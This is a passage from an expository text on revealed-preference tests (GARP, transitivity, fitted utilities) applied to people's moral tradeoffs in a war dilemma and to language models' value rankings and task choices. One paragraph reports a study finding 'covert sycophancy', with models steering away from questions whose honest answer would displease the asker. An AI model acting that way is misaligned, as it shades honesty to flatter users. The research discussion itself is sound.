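- Some locally nonsatiated utility function fits the choices. This means that, however close you stay to any outcome, you can find a better one.
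- The choices satisfy GARP.
- Some strictly increasing, continuous and concave utility function fits the choices. For such a function, more is always better, and further gains of the same kind never add more than earlier ones did.

The first statement implies the second. If an agent maximizes a locally nonsatiated utility function, each outcome in a chain of revealed preferences has no more utility than the one before it, and has less if the preference is strict. A chain that includes a strict preference therefore can't return to its starting outcome, because that outcome would have more utility than itself.

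*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) sets out how to construct a well-shaped utility function from choices that obey GARP. For each verdict *t*, the analyst looks for a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which converts spending into utility. For every pair of verdicts *r* and *t*, the utility Uᵣ of the outcome chosen in *r* must be at most Uₜ plus λₜ times the amount by which that outcome would exceed the budget in *t*. Such numbers always exist if the choices obey GARP. Each verdict then gives a linear formula, and the utility of any outcome is the lowest value that any of these formulas gives it.

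Take a respondent who chooses (1, 4) in the first scenario and (4, 0) in the second. With both utility levels set to 0 and both λs to 1, the function is

u(c, s) = the smaller of 2c + s − 6 and 1.25c + s − 5.

The expression 2c + s − 6 equals zero everywhere on the first budget line, so no outcome there can score above zero, and (1, 4) scores exactly zero. Likewise, (4, 0) scores zero, and no outcome on the second line can score higher. The function therefore fits both verdicts.

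Many other functions also fit the verdicts, because multiplying either formula by any positive number gives another. These functions can rank other outcomes differently. The original function scores (2, 1) at −1.5 and (0, 4) at −2, so it ranks (2, 1) higher. Multiplying the second formula by ten changes the scores to −15 and −10, which reverses the order. Passing the GARP test shows that a respondent's verdicts are rationalizable, but it does not identify her ranking.

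The theorem strictly concerns complete budget lines, but the respondents saw rounded lists. For those lists, the absence of contradictory cycles still guarantees that some complete and transitive ranking fits the verdicts and puts more lives above fewer, but it does not alone guarantee the concave shape.

### How many people passed, and how hard it was

In the baseline frame, 71% of respondents made no violations, versus 77% and 78% in the two variants. Guzmán and colleagues compared these results with those of several kinds of simulated agent, shown here for the baseline frame.

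| Respondents or simulated agents | No violations | Median violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 71% | 0 |
| Respondents who compromised at least once | 59% | 0 |
| Consistent agents with one random mistake | 39% | 1 |
| Consistent extreme choosers who compromise at random | 39% | 3 |
| Agents that respond to incentives | about 0% | 45 |
| Random responders | about 0% | 61 |

The simulations measure the test's power, meaning its chance of catching an agent that is not maximizing anything. With only two scenarios, the test would have little power, because someone who picked at random from the two lists above would contradict herself in only 5 of the 20 possible combinations. If she chose (0, 6) in the first scenario, no second choice could contradict it, because (0, 6) lies beyond the second budget. With 21 scenarios whose budget lines often cross, almost no random responder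 passes.

The test's power depends on the alternative, though. It misses 39% of agents that make one random mistake, so a clean record does not prove that every answer was deliberate. The agents that respond to incentives are also a less demanding comparison than their name suggests, because the researchers took each agent's answer to each scenario from a randomly chosen respondent. As a group, these agents save more soldiers when bombing is more effective, just as people do, but each one combines answers from people who may weigh lives differently. Their median of 45 violations (38 and 36 in the other frames) shows that 21 strangers' answers rarely fit one ranking. It is weaker evidence about a single person who adjusts to incentives steadily.

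The test has no power against respondents who always spare every civilian or always save every soldier, because those choices cannot violate GARP. In the baseline frame, 31% of respondents made one of these choices every time. The figure rose to 38% when the civilians had supported the war and 46% when the soldiers had volunteered. These increases account for most of the rise in the overall pass rate. Among respondents who compromised, 64% and 58% passed in those two frames, close to the baseline's 59%.

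People who give the same answer every time may not be expressing a moral view. Guzmán and colleagues mention that Harbaugh and others could not use economists as a control group in an earlier study, because many of them picked the same extreme every time and later admitted doing so to avoid embarrassing GARP violations.

The respondents who compromised are therefore the more informative group. Across both frames, 71% of respondents compromised at least once, and those who did so in a given frame chose a compromise in 58% of the scenarios that offered one. Random answers produce the most violations, a median of 63, when someone compromises six or seven times. In each frame, at least 86% of the respondents who compromised that often made seven violations or fewer.

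### Weights for an average respondent

To estimate how much respondents valued the two groups, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answer in each scenario. It has the form

v(c, s) = α^(1 − k) · c^k + (1 − α)^(1 − k) · s^k, with k = 1 − 1/σ.

Here α is the weight on civilians, 1 − α is the weight on soldiers, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers lost for each civilian spared. The estimates of σ were close to 2 in all three frames. When σ is exactly 2, the function simplifies to √(αc) + √((1 − α)s), so each additional civilian or soldier spared adds less than the one before.

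| Frame | Weight on civilians (α) | Soldiers worth one civilian when c = s | Always spared all civilians | Always saved all soldiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 | 9% | 29% |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 1.3 | 14% | 17% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.1 | 36% | 10% |

The third column is calculated from the fitted parameters and gives the exchange rate only where equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive. Under this function the rate changes with the outcome, so a weight of 0.61 does not mean that people would trade civilians for soldiers at a fixed rate. For example, with σ at 2, if four times as many soldiers as civilians survive, one more civilian is worth twice as many soldiers as the table shows.

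The function fits the 63 averages very closely, with an R-squared of 0.9975, but an average can differ from every individual's answer. If half the respondents always spared every civilian and the other half always saved every soldier, the average answer would save half of each group in every scenario, and the fitted function would describe someone who always compromises. In the frame with volunteer soldiers, nearly half the respondents did stick to one extreme or the other. The shift from 0.49 to 0.80 partly reflects a change in how many people took each extreme position, and the fitted exchange rate may not be close to any individual's.

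### What extreme answers leave open

For a person who never compromises, the simplest candidate is a linear function, v = αc + (1 − α)s, which values each civilian at a fixed r = α/(1 − α) soldiers. Such a person spares every civilian when fewer than r soldiers die for each civilian spared, and sacrifices every civilian when more than r would die.

Someone who spares every civilian in all 21 scenarios must have a rate of at least 7, because in one scenario she lets 7 million soldiers die to spare 1 million civilians. Her answers set no upper limit. She might bomb if each civilian death saved eight soldiers, or only if it saved a million. As with Mara's refusals to lie, an absolute ban fits her answers equally well. Guzmán and colleagues write the ban as a lexicographic rule: spare as many civilians as possible, and count soldiers only to break ties.

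At the other extreme, somebody who always saves the soldiers has a rate of at most 7/6, or about 1.17, since in one scenario she gave up 6 million civilians to save 7 million soldiers. The researchers call this pattern "utilitarian". A person who counts every life equally, with a rate of 1, would show it, but so would a person who values a civilian at 1.1 soldiers or one who gives civilians no weight at all. The design cannot distinguish these people because bombing saved more than one soldier per civilian killed in every scenario. If it saved only one soldier for every two civilians killed, the person who counts lives equally would refuse to bomb, and the person who gives civilians no weight would still bomb.

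Respondents who switch between the extremes reveal more about their values, provided that a linear function describes those values. If a respondent spares the civilians at a rate of 3 and sacrifices them at 3.5, her own exchange rate is between 3 and 3.5. Only about 6% of respondents in the baseline frame switched without ever compromising.

A single compromise verdict bounds a respondent's tradeoff between civilians and soldiers from both sides. Suppose she chooses (2, 2) in the scenario where each additional civilian means 2 fewer soldiers. She declined (1, 4), so starting from (2, 2), she considers losing a million civilians at least as bad as gaining 2 million soldiers is good. She also declined (3, 0), so she considers gaining a million civilians at most as good as losing 2 million soldiers is bad. A linear function could produce this choice only if its rate were exactly 2, which would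 make her indifferent among all four options. Repeated compromises across scenarios with different rates therefore count strongly against a constant exchange rate, although many curved functions would still fit them.

### The assumptions behind a pass

Guzmán and colleagues assumed that people's rightness functions (their moral utility functions) are "well-behaved" in order to rule out complete indifference, which would fit any verdicts. Well-behaved functions are continuous, saving more lives is always better under them, and the curves joining equally right outcomes are convex. Convexity means that the more civilians have already died, the more soldiers must be saved to make up for each further civilian death.

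The test depends mainly on the second assumption. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) points out that maximizing a utility function implies GARP only under some such condition on what the agent finds desirable. A person who wanted losses to fall equally on civilians and soldiers might reject an outcome that saved more soldiers and no more civilians. She could rank outcomes consistently and still fail the test. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it biases the test against their hypothesis, since it can only make consistent people look inconsistent.

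GARP cannot test convexity on full budget lines. By Afriat's theorem, if any locally nonsatiated function fits the choices, a concave one does too, and concave functions have convex level curves. Guzmán and colleagues write that their results "confirmed our guess" that most respondents have well-behaved functions, but the results show only that such functions could account for most respondents' answers.

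The test's result also depends on how the researchers describe the outcomes. Respondents read about deaths, which the researchers converted into lives spared and saved before running the test. Under that description, someone who chooses (2, 2) in both of the scenarios above has picked the same outcome twice, so she passes. In terms of deaths, she first chooses 1 million civilian and 4 million soldier deaths over 2 million of each. In the second scenario she chooses 2 million civilian and 3 million soldier deaths over 1 million civilian and 4 million soldier deaths. If fewer deaths are better, these verdicts form a cycle. Whether she is consistent depends on whether she cares about the number of people rescued or the number who die.

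### A new function for each frame

GARP tests whether verdicts are consistent within a frame. Between frames, 78% of respondents changed some of their verdicts, and 49% of those respondents made no GARP violations in either frame. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a temporary rightness function for the current situation and replaces it when the situation changes.

The verdicts fit equally well with another account, in which a person has one lasting function that depends on who volunteered and who supported the war as well as on the numbers of lives. When those facts are held fixed, this one function looks like a separate function for each frame. The researchers' notation, v(x, β), allows this reading because β stands for parameters that the mind computes from the situation. If the rule for computing β never changes, that rule and v together make up a single lasting function.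 No record of choices could show whether the mind stores this function or rebuilds it each time.

Letting the function vary also weakens the test unless something limits the variation. If any change of circumstances could bring any new function, verdicts from different situations could never conflict. Guzmán and colleagues therefore added a coherence test requiring that when a group becomes willing, a respondent accept at least as much harm to it as before. In 69% of cases respondents met this condition in all 21 scenarios, compared with less than 1% of simulated agents that responded to incentives. This is good evidence that most people's verdicts shift in an orderly direction, but it does not let an observer calculate the weights in one frame from verdicts in another.

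### The dispute with Greene

The study's main target was the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In the version that Guzmán and colleagues tested, the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an alarm-like emotion that forbids it, while slower reasoning adds up the lives. In 2012 Cushman and Greene suggested that such emotional demands are "non-negotiable", so the mind cannot weigh them against other values. They called this speculative and asked for a test. Guzmán and colleagues took the idea to predict that people would choose only extremes, apart from occasional mistakes.

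In a letter to the journal, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), Greene objected that his theory does not rule out compromise. He cited his 2014 work with Amitai Shenhav on how the brain combines emotional aversion with an assessment of consequences. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, call this an integrative theory of that region's role.

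In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had missed their central point, which was that his theory cannot explain compromises that respect GARP, even if it permits compromises. They wrote that responding to incentives is not enough to ensure choices respect GARP, because their simulated agents responded to incentives and still made many violations. They added that the 2014 paper never discusses compromises, and that its model is too vague to predict how many civilians a person would sacrifice.

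The evidence does count against the version of the theory in which people want only extremes and compromise by accident. If that version were true, most compromisers would have compromised only once or twice, but 85% of them did so at least three times. Their consistency under GARP makes accident even less likely, although the number of compromises is enough to count against this version on its own.

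GARP cannot determine whether the verdicts came from a different process that combines emotion and reasoning. If such a process scores each outcome and picks the one with the highest score, its choices will satisfy GARP whatever goes into the score. Cosmides and colleagues are right that Greene's model does not specify such a process. The model is therefore incomplete, but a completed version might still match the data.

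A person can also pass the test by following a rule of thumb, without maximizing anything. Guzmán and colleagues argue that neither rules of thumb nor deliberate reasoning can yield consistent compromises, because a person would have to check each answer against as many as 435 earlier comparisons. But the rule "spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers" requires no memory of earlier answers. On full budget lines, it picks exactly the outcomes that maximize c × s, so it never violates GARP. A more flexible rule also passes, in which the fraction of soldiers saved depends only on the price of sparing a civilian and never falls as that price rises. Rounding could cause a few violations, but far fewer than 45.

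In the university's announcement (Estrada, 2022, *The World According to GARP*), Guzmán called a system that constructs and maximizes a rightness function "the best explanation" of verdicts that respect GARP. This is a claim about what happens in the mind, but the rules of thumb just described would produce the same choices. Experiments that interfere with the process might distinguish the two explanations, for example by making people answer under time pressure or while remembering a list of digits.

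## Language models tested for a ranking of moral values

Respondents to the war dilemma gave one choice per scenario, which did not show how close each decision was. Researchers can measure this for many language models. Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a number) that could come next. When the only sensible answers are "1" and "2", the probabilities of those two tokens show which answer the model favors and how strongly.

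*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to check whether the moral choices of five models fit a ranking. The models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each had to choose the morally worse of two situations. For example, they compared a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel with a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

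Each situation, or vignette, violates one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values people weigh in moral judgment. The principles are physical care (the squirrel), emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty (the bake sale) and sanctity. The researchers took vignettes that people had already rated for wrongness and sorted them into six levels of severity, with one vignette per principle at each level. The seven vignettes at each level form 21 pairs. Every model judged each pair in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in all.

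### What counts as a noisy ranking

A model that gives the squirrel an 80% chance of being the worse case has not contradicted itself, but it has not followed a strict ranking without exception either. Wasson and colleagues tested each set against three standards:

- One ranking with errors: in every pair, the model gives the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50%.
- One firm ranking: the same, but with a probability of at least 90% in every pair.
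- A mixture of rankings: the model behaves as if, before each choice, it drew a complete ranking at random from a fixed pool and then followed it without error.

A mixture of rankings can produce majority choices that no single ranking matches. Suppose an agent uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy a third of the time each. It then picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, although each ranking is transitive.

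An agent can also fail the mixture test but pass the test for one ranking with errors. For example, an agent might always pick x over y and y over z, but pick x over z only half the time. It fails the mixture test because its first two choices require every ranking in its pool to put x above z, so it should always pick x over z. It passes the test for one ranking with errors because 50% is enough.

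To test for mixtures, Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 strict rankings of seven principles and had a computer search for a weighted average of the rankings that reproduced a set's 21 probabilities.

### How the five models did

The table gives the number of sets, out of 12, in which each model met each standard.

| Model | One ranking with errors | One firm ranking | Mixture of rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
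| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The 60% pass rate is far above chance. A model that chose at random in each of the 21 pairs would pass only about one set in 416. Even Llama 4, which did worst, passed far more often than that.

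The other two pass rates are harder to interpret because a model can fail the 90% standard when it sees the options as nearly equal. At the second level of severity, for example, human raters gave the physical care, emotional care and sanctity vignettes the same average score, so even an agent with stable values might hesitate among them.

A model can fail the mixture test because of small differences between high probabilities. If a model picks x over y 99% of the time and y over z 99% of the time, any mixture must put x over z at least 98% of the time. A model that picks x over z 92% of the time fails, even though it clearly follows the ranking xyz. Llama 4 passed the 90% standard and failed the mixture test on the same set. The 22% therefore counts against the idea that models sample from a pool of complete rankings, but many of the failing sets may still have had a clear order.

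A set can fail the test for one ranking because of only a few vignettes. GPT-5.2 failed only at the second severity level, and only because its choices formed a circle among three vignettes: a staff member who interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy who insults a woman's looks, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. Dropping any one of these would leave a ranking of the other six. DeepSeek's choices also formed a circle among these three.

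Wasson and colleagues think a model must have a ranking of moral values to count as weighing them at all. A model that fails this test isn't weighing values on a single fixed scale, but it could still be using a process in which different features matter in different comparisons, like the woman who compared boxes of ornaments by whichever ball she liked.

### Swapping the two options

The order of the two vignettes is morally irrelevant, so a model whose choices depend only on the violations should make the same choice in either order. The researchers compared the two orders at each of six severity levels for each of five models, for a total of 30 comparisons. In 8 of them (27%), swapping the order changed whether the model's choices fitted one ranking. In 26 (87%), it changed the ranking itself or the list of circles.

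The 87% lumps together very different changes. GPT-5.2 changed at three levels, and at each of them the swap reversed only one or two of its 21 verdicts. Llama 4's rankings at the fifth level, from worst violation to least bad, were:

- original order: sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty
- swapped order: loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity

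The second list is almost the reverse of the first. Only authority and emotional care kept the same order relative to each other. In the other 20 pairs, Llama 4 favored the same number, 1 or 2, after the vignettes were swapped. Grok at the first level and Gemini at the fifth also reversed 20 of 21 verdicts.

All six of these sets pass the test for one ranking, which shows that a pass in a single presentation order can mean very little. If every pair lists the principles in the same sequence, with physical care always before loyalty and loyalty always before sanctity, a model that ignores the vignettes and always answers "1" will produce a flawless ranking and meet all three standards. To rule this out, an observer needs the same ranking from both orders. Only 2 of the 30 comparisons, both with GPT-5.2, met this requirement, although some others came close.

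In other kinds of choice, a bias towards one position can be harmless. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that all but one of the open-weight models it covers leaned towards the first option on the menu, but only when the options were identical, so the bias had no economic effect. The moral vignettes differ from each other, so a position bias changes which violation the model condemns.

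People's moral judgments also depend on the method used to elicit them. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that changing the method could reverse which of two actions people judged more moral (*Moral preference reversals*). Such instability does not by itself set language models apart from people, but it does limit what an observer can infer from a ranking elicited in only one way.

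### Rankings that appear only in the average

Researchers often average an agent's answers over many questions before looking for a pattern, which can lead to errors. Suppose a model judges a lie, a betrayal and an injury in two sets of vignettes. The table gives the probability that it finds the first violation in each pair worse than the second.

| Comparison | First set | Second set | Average |
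| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie worse than betrayal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Betrayal worse than injury | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Lie worse than injury | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the lie beats the betrayal, the betrayal beats the injury, and the injury beats the lie. The second set has the reverse cycle. Neither set fits a single ranking or a mixture of rankings. In the first set, for instance, any mixture would have to put the lie above the injury at least 80% of the time. Yet the averages across the two sets pass both tests and give the order lie, betrayal, injury, which the model did not show in either set.

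Averaging across sets can only help a model pass the mixture test. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so a model that passes in every set must also pass in the average, and one that fails in every set may still pass in the average. Averaging can help or hurt a model on the test for one ranking.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. With these averages, four of the five models passed both the test for one ranking and the mixture test, though none met the 90% standard. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets had. Llama 4, the fifth model, had 11 circles in its averaged choices, more than in any of its separate sets.

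For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the rankings from individual sets. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking does match its rankings at the fourth severity level, in both presentation orders, according to the tables of Wasson and colleagues, although they write that it matches none. GPT-5.2 therefore followed its averaged ranking in some sets but not in others.

Averaging over presentation orders can also help show whether a model leans towards physical care. If the model condemns the squirrel's killer 95% of the time when she comes first and 40% of the time when she comes second, the average of 67.5% suggests that the content has some influence once the effect of position cancels out. But the average is a poor predictor of the model's next verdict when the killer comes second.

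### Vignettes or values

Even a ranking that stayed the same in both orders would rank seven sentences, and it may not match how the model ranks the values behind them. At each level, a single vignette represents each value, and the acts described are not equally bad. Human raters scored running over a squirrel on purpose, which represents physical care, 3.2 out of 5 for wrongness. They scored holding a bake sale for the wrong team, which represents loyalty, 1.9. Someone who put loyalty above every other value could still think that running over the squirrel was worse.

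Physical care violations have higher ratings than loyalty violations at all six levels of the test. From highest to lowest average rating, the principles are physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini both match this order, except that emotional care and liberty are swapped. The apparent hierarchy of values in these models could be mostly an estimate of how bad people find each particular act.

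Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that severity and principle may both affect the rankings, and they did not check whether the models would assign the vignettes to the same principles as people do. Neither problem affects their tests of transitivity, because preferences among seven sentences can be circular whatever the sentences represent. To learn about values, an observer would need many vignettes for each principle, including mild violations of care paired with grave betrayals. The observer could then see whether a principle keeps its rank as severity varies.

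### Twenty-eight people on the same kind of test

The design follows an earlier experiment with human subjects. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of model on the choices of 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with both a single noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings. A version that allowed very little noise did poorly. A statistical comparison of the models favored the view that people are uncertain among several transitive orders.

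The study of people used a less strict test than the study of language models, so the results are not directly comparable, although all 28 people appeared to do better than any of the five models. Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials, so a person fails only if the violation is too large to attribute to chance. The models' probabilities are exact, so a gap of a few percentage points is enough for a model to fail.

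The human experiment also pooled data. Wasson and colleagues cite it as an example of research that combines responses across items, conditions or blocks. If a person's repeated trials used different vignettes for the same pair of principles, her estimated probabilities are averages like those that made Gemini look consistent. In that case, it is fairer to compare people with the models' averaged choices. Four out of five models passed the same two tests on those averages and, like the people, failed the strict one. This comparison gives little evidence that people rank moral values more coherently than these models do. Testing people on individual vignette sets would be more informative, but each person would have to answer the same questions many times.

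Pooling also affects an earlier result about language models. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, and seldom found substantial evidence against transitivity. They pooled the answers over both presentation orders and ten random seeds. A model that always picked the gamble presented first would therefore have chosen each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, which looks like indifference among all the gambles and so satisfies transitivity.

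### An earlier test with budgets

An earlier paper, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), applied GARP, the consistency test from the war dilemma, to 39 models available in October 2024. Each model answered five ethical questions over 161 rounds. It rated from 0 to 5 how far it agreed that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, to let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient, to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society, to risk harming a few to save many, and to restrict autonomy for the general welfare.

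The models answered freely only in the first round. In each of the other 160, they picked one of 100 ready-made lists of five answers, all of which met a constraint like a shopper's budget. In one round, for example, the answers had to add up to 12 with the answer about truth counted twice, so agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with others. The lists (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 1, 1, 1) both qualify. Other rounds counted a different answer twice, or measured some answers down from 5 instead of up from 0.

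No model satisfied GARP strictly, so Seror measured how far each one fell short using the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 when there are no contradictions. The highest score was 0.417. At a score of 0.4, the contradictions disappear only if the analyst stops counting each choice as preferred to answers that would have used more than 40% of the budget. Part of the shortfall may come from the design, because a list of 100 options could leave out the answer that a consistent model would have chosen.

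Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 datasets in which a computer picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random datasets scored as high as it did. The comparison also guards against models that ignore the content. Several models picked "Option 1" in every round, which was equivalent to picking at random because the options came in random order.

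Seven models passed, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed, and seven or more would have passed about 0.3% of the time, assuming the results were independent. Some of the models therefore probably answered more consistently than chance, but the count doesn't show which of the seven passed by luck. For five of the models, more than 95% of the random datasets scored at least as high.

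For the seven models that passed, Seror also fitted a utility function with an ideal answer to each question and a weight for how much that question matters. A fitting procedure returns these numbers for any data, even data that no utility function could have produced. When choices violate GARP, the fitted function is only the closest of its type and may still describe them poorly. Seror warns that this limits the validity of the estimates.

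The estimates give another reason for caution. The ideal answers all fell between 2.2 and 3.1, near the midpoint of 2.5, and the weights were all fairly close to 0.2, the weight each question would get if all five counted equally. The design treats the five questions almost identically, so random answers should also produce ideals near the midpoint and nearly equal weights. The estimates therefore may not reflect the mostly neutral moral stance that Seror infers from them. Llama 3.2-1b answered 0 to every question in the free round, yet its fitted ideals lay between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that it may have censored itself when it answered freely, but noise in the other 160 rounds would explain the gap equally well. Fitting the same function to the random datasets would show how much of the apparent neutrality comes from the design.

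### Answers without reasoning

Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning because they could not extract choice probabilities after a model had deliberated. They also had to exclude Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide token probabilities. They told the models to answer with only a number, and the two labels received at least 98% of the probability on average in every model. The first token was therefore a fair record of a model's immediate answer, but that answer may not match what the model would conclude after reasoning.

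*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models against the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models satisfied them more often when they could write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning also made models more likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value. A model that chooses by expected value will choose transitively, because numbers have an order. No such formula applies to the squirrel and the bake sale, so reasoning may improve consistency less there.

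## Language models' fitted utilities in different settings

Each set of choices that Wasson and colleagues collected covered only seven vignettes, and a single ranking fitted 60% of the sets. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger case that language models have stable values, with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They treated a model that answered "A" in both orders as indifferent between the two outcomes.

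### How choices become utilities

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the most informative ones, mainly pairs whose order was still unclear. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve instead of a single number. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). For each choice, the agent in effect draws one value from each outcome's curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The chance of choosing x over y is therefore

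P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are ½, the agent chooses x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69% of the time.

Like Seror's procedure, this one returns utilities even if the choices form cycles. The evidence for coherence is therefore how accurately the averages predict the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that this accuracy rose with a model's capability, and that cycles became rarer. An agent that tossed a coin would produce a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes 25% of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

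This result is closer to the one from the seven vignettes than it looks. Seven items contain 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them rules out a ranking of all seven. If each group independently had a 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of sets of seven would have no consistent ranking. The vignettes at each level were also similar in severity, whereas three outcomes drawn from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids are usually easy to rank.

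The fitted utilities also predicted some other answers. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate utilities from the models' internal activations with a linear formula. This only partly supports a mentalist reading of the ordering, because a model can encode how good an outcome is without using that information to choose.

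Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N units of each good. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is ln N in one country and ln N + 2.3 in another. Saving one life in the second country then has a utility of 2.3, and so does saving ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This method gave GPT-4o a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Small changes in utility produce large changes in these rates. If the gap were 3.0 instead of 2.3, the rate would be twenty to one.

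GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions in the middle of software logs. None of these variations changed what the model's answer was for.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Nothing happened to the models in these experiments as a result of their answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. In one experiment, a model chose whether to do a task, such as alphabetizing words or inventing metaphors, a given number of times or twice that number. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and most of the questions came from Quora. In the third, it chose between pairs of professional tasks from various industries.

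Wang and colleagues compare this design with economics experiments in which subjects receive the gamble they choose. The comparison assumes that the work matters to the model in some way, as money does to a person. The experiment with short and long tasks gives some support to that assumption. When tedious and creative tasks were matched for output length, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models. But a model might make the same choices simply because it had learned how people talk about dull chores.

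Preferences were again more coherent in more capable models. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 after the researchers removed models that strongly favored one position. On the professional tasks, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it.

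When choosing between two questions to answer, models avoided those whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. With other features held constant, the estimated odds were about six to one against choosing such a question. The researchers call this covert sycophancy. A model might do this because it puts the asker's comfort above honesty. A model that puts honesty first but would rather not upset anybody might do the same, since picking the other question lets it avoid both lying and giving bad news. To tell these models apart, an observer would have to make them answer the unwelcome question.

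### Preferred outcomes as rewards

If a fitted utility describes something the model wants, it might affect how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices among outcomes in four areas: political policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, by country or by animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

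The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, which ranked high in the model's utilities in one prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The study also used other pairs of prompts to check whether the judges could detect better work.

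| Prompt of interest | Compared with | How often its text won | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward the model ranked high | Reward it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful reward | No reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred reward had no detectable effect on the win rate, and any average effect is probably below four percentage points. Even when the reward was saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better than in a competition with no stated reward. An appeal for more effort produced better texts, so the models had room to improve. Harmful rewards made their work worse, so they did not simply ignore the rewards.

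Zhou and Ackerman conclude that utilities fitted to a model's choices do not measure desires that motivate its behaviour. This is a reasonable conclusion about effort on these tasks, but the result does not show that the models lack preferences between the outcomes. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A fitted utility may therefore predict what a model recommends but not how well it performs a task.

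### The same comparisons inside a writing task

People seldom ask a model which state of the world it prefers, but the writing they ask for may require a judgment about values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same comparisons in five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and the question on its own. The models could reason briefly within the setting before choosing A or B. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

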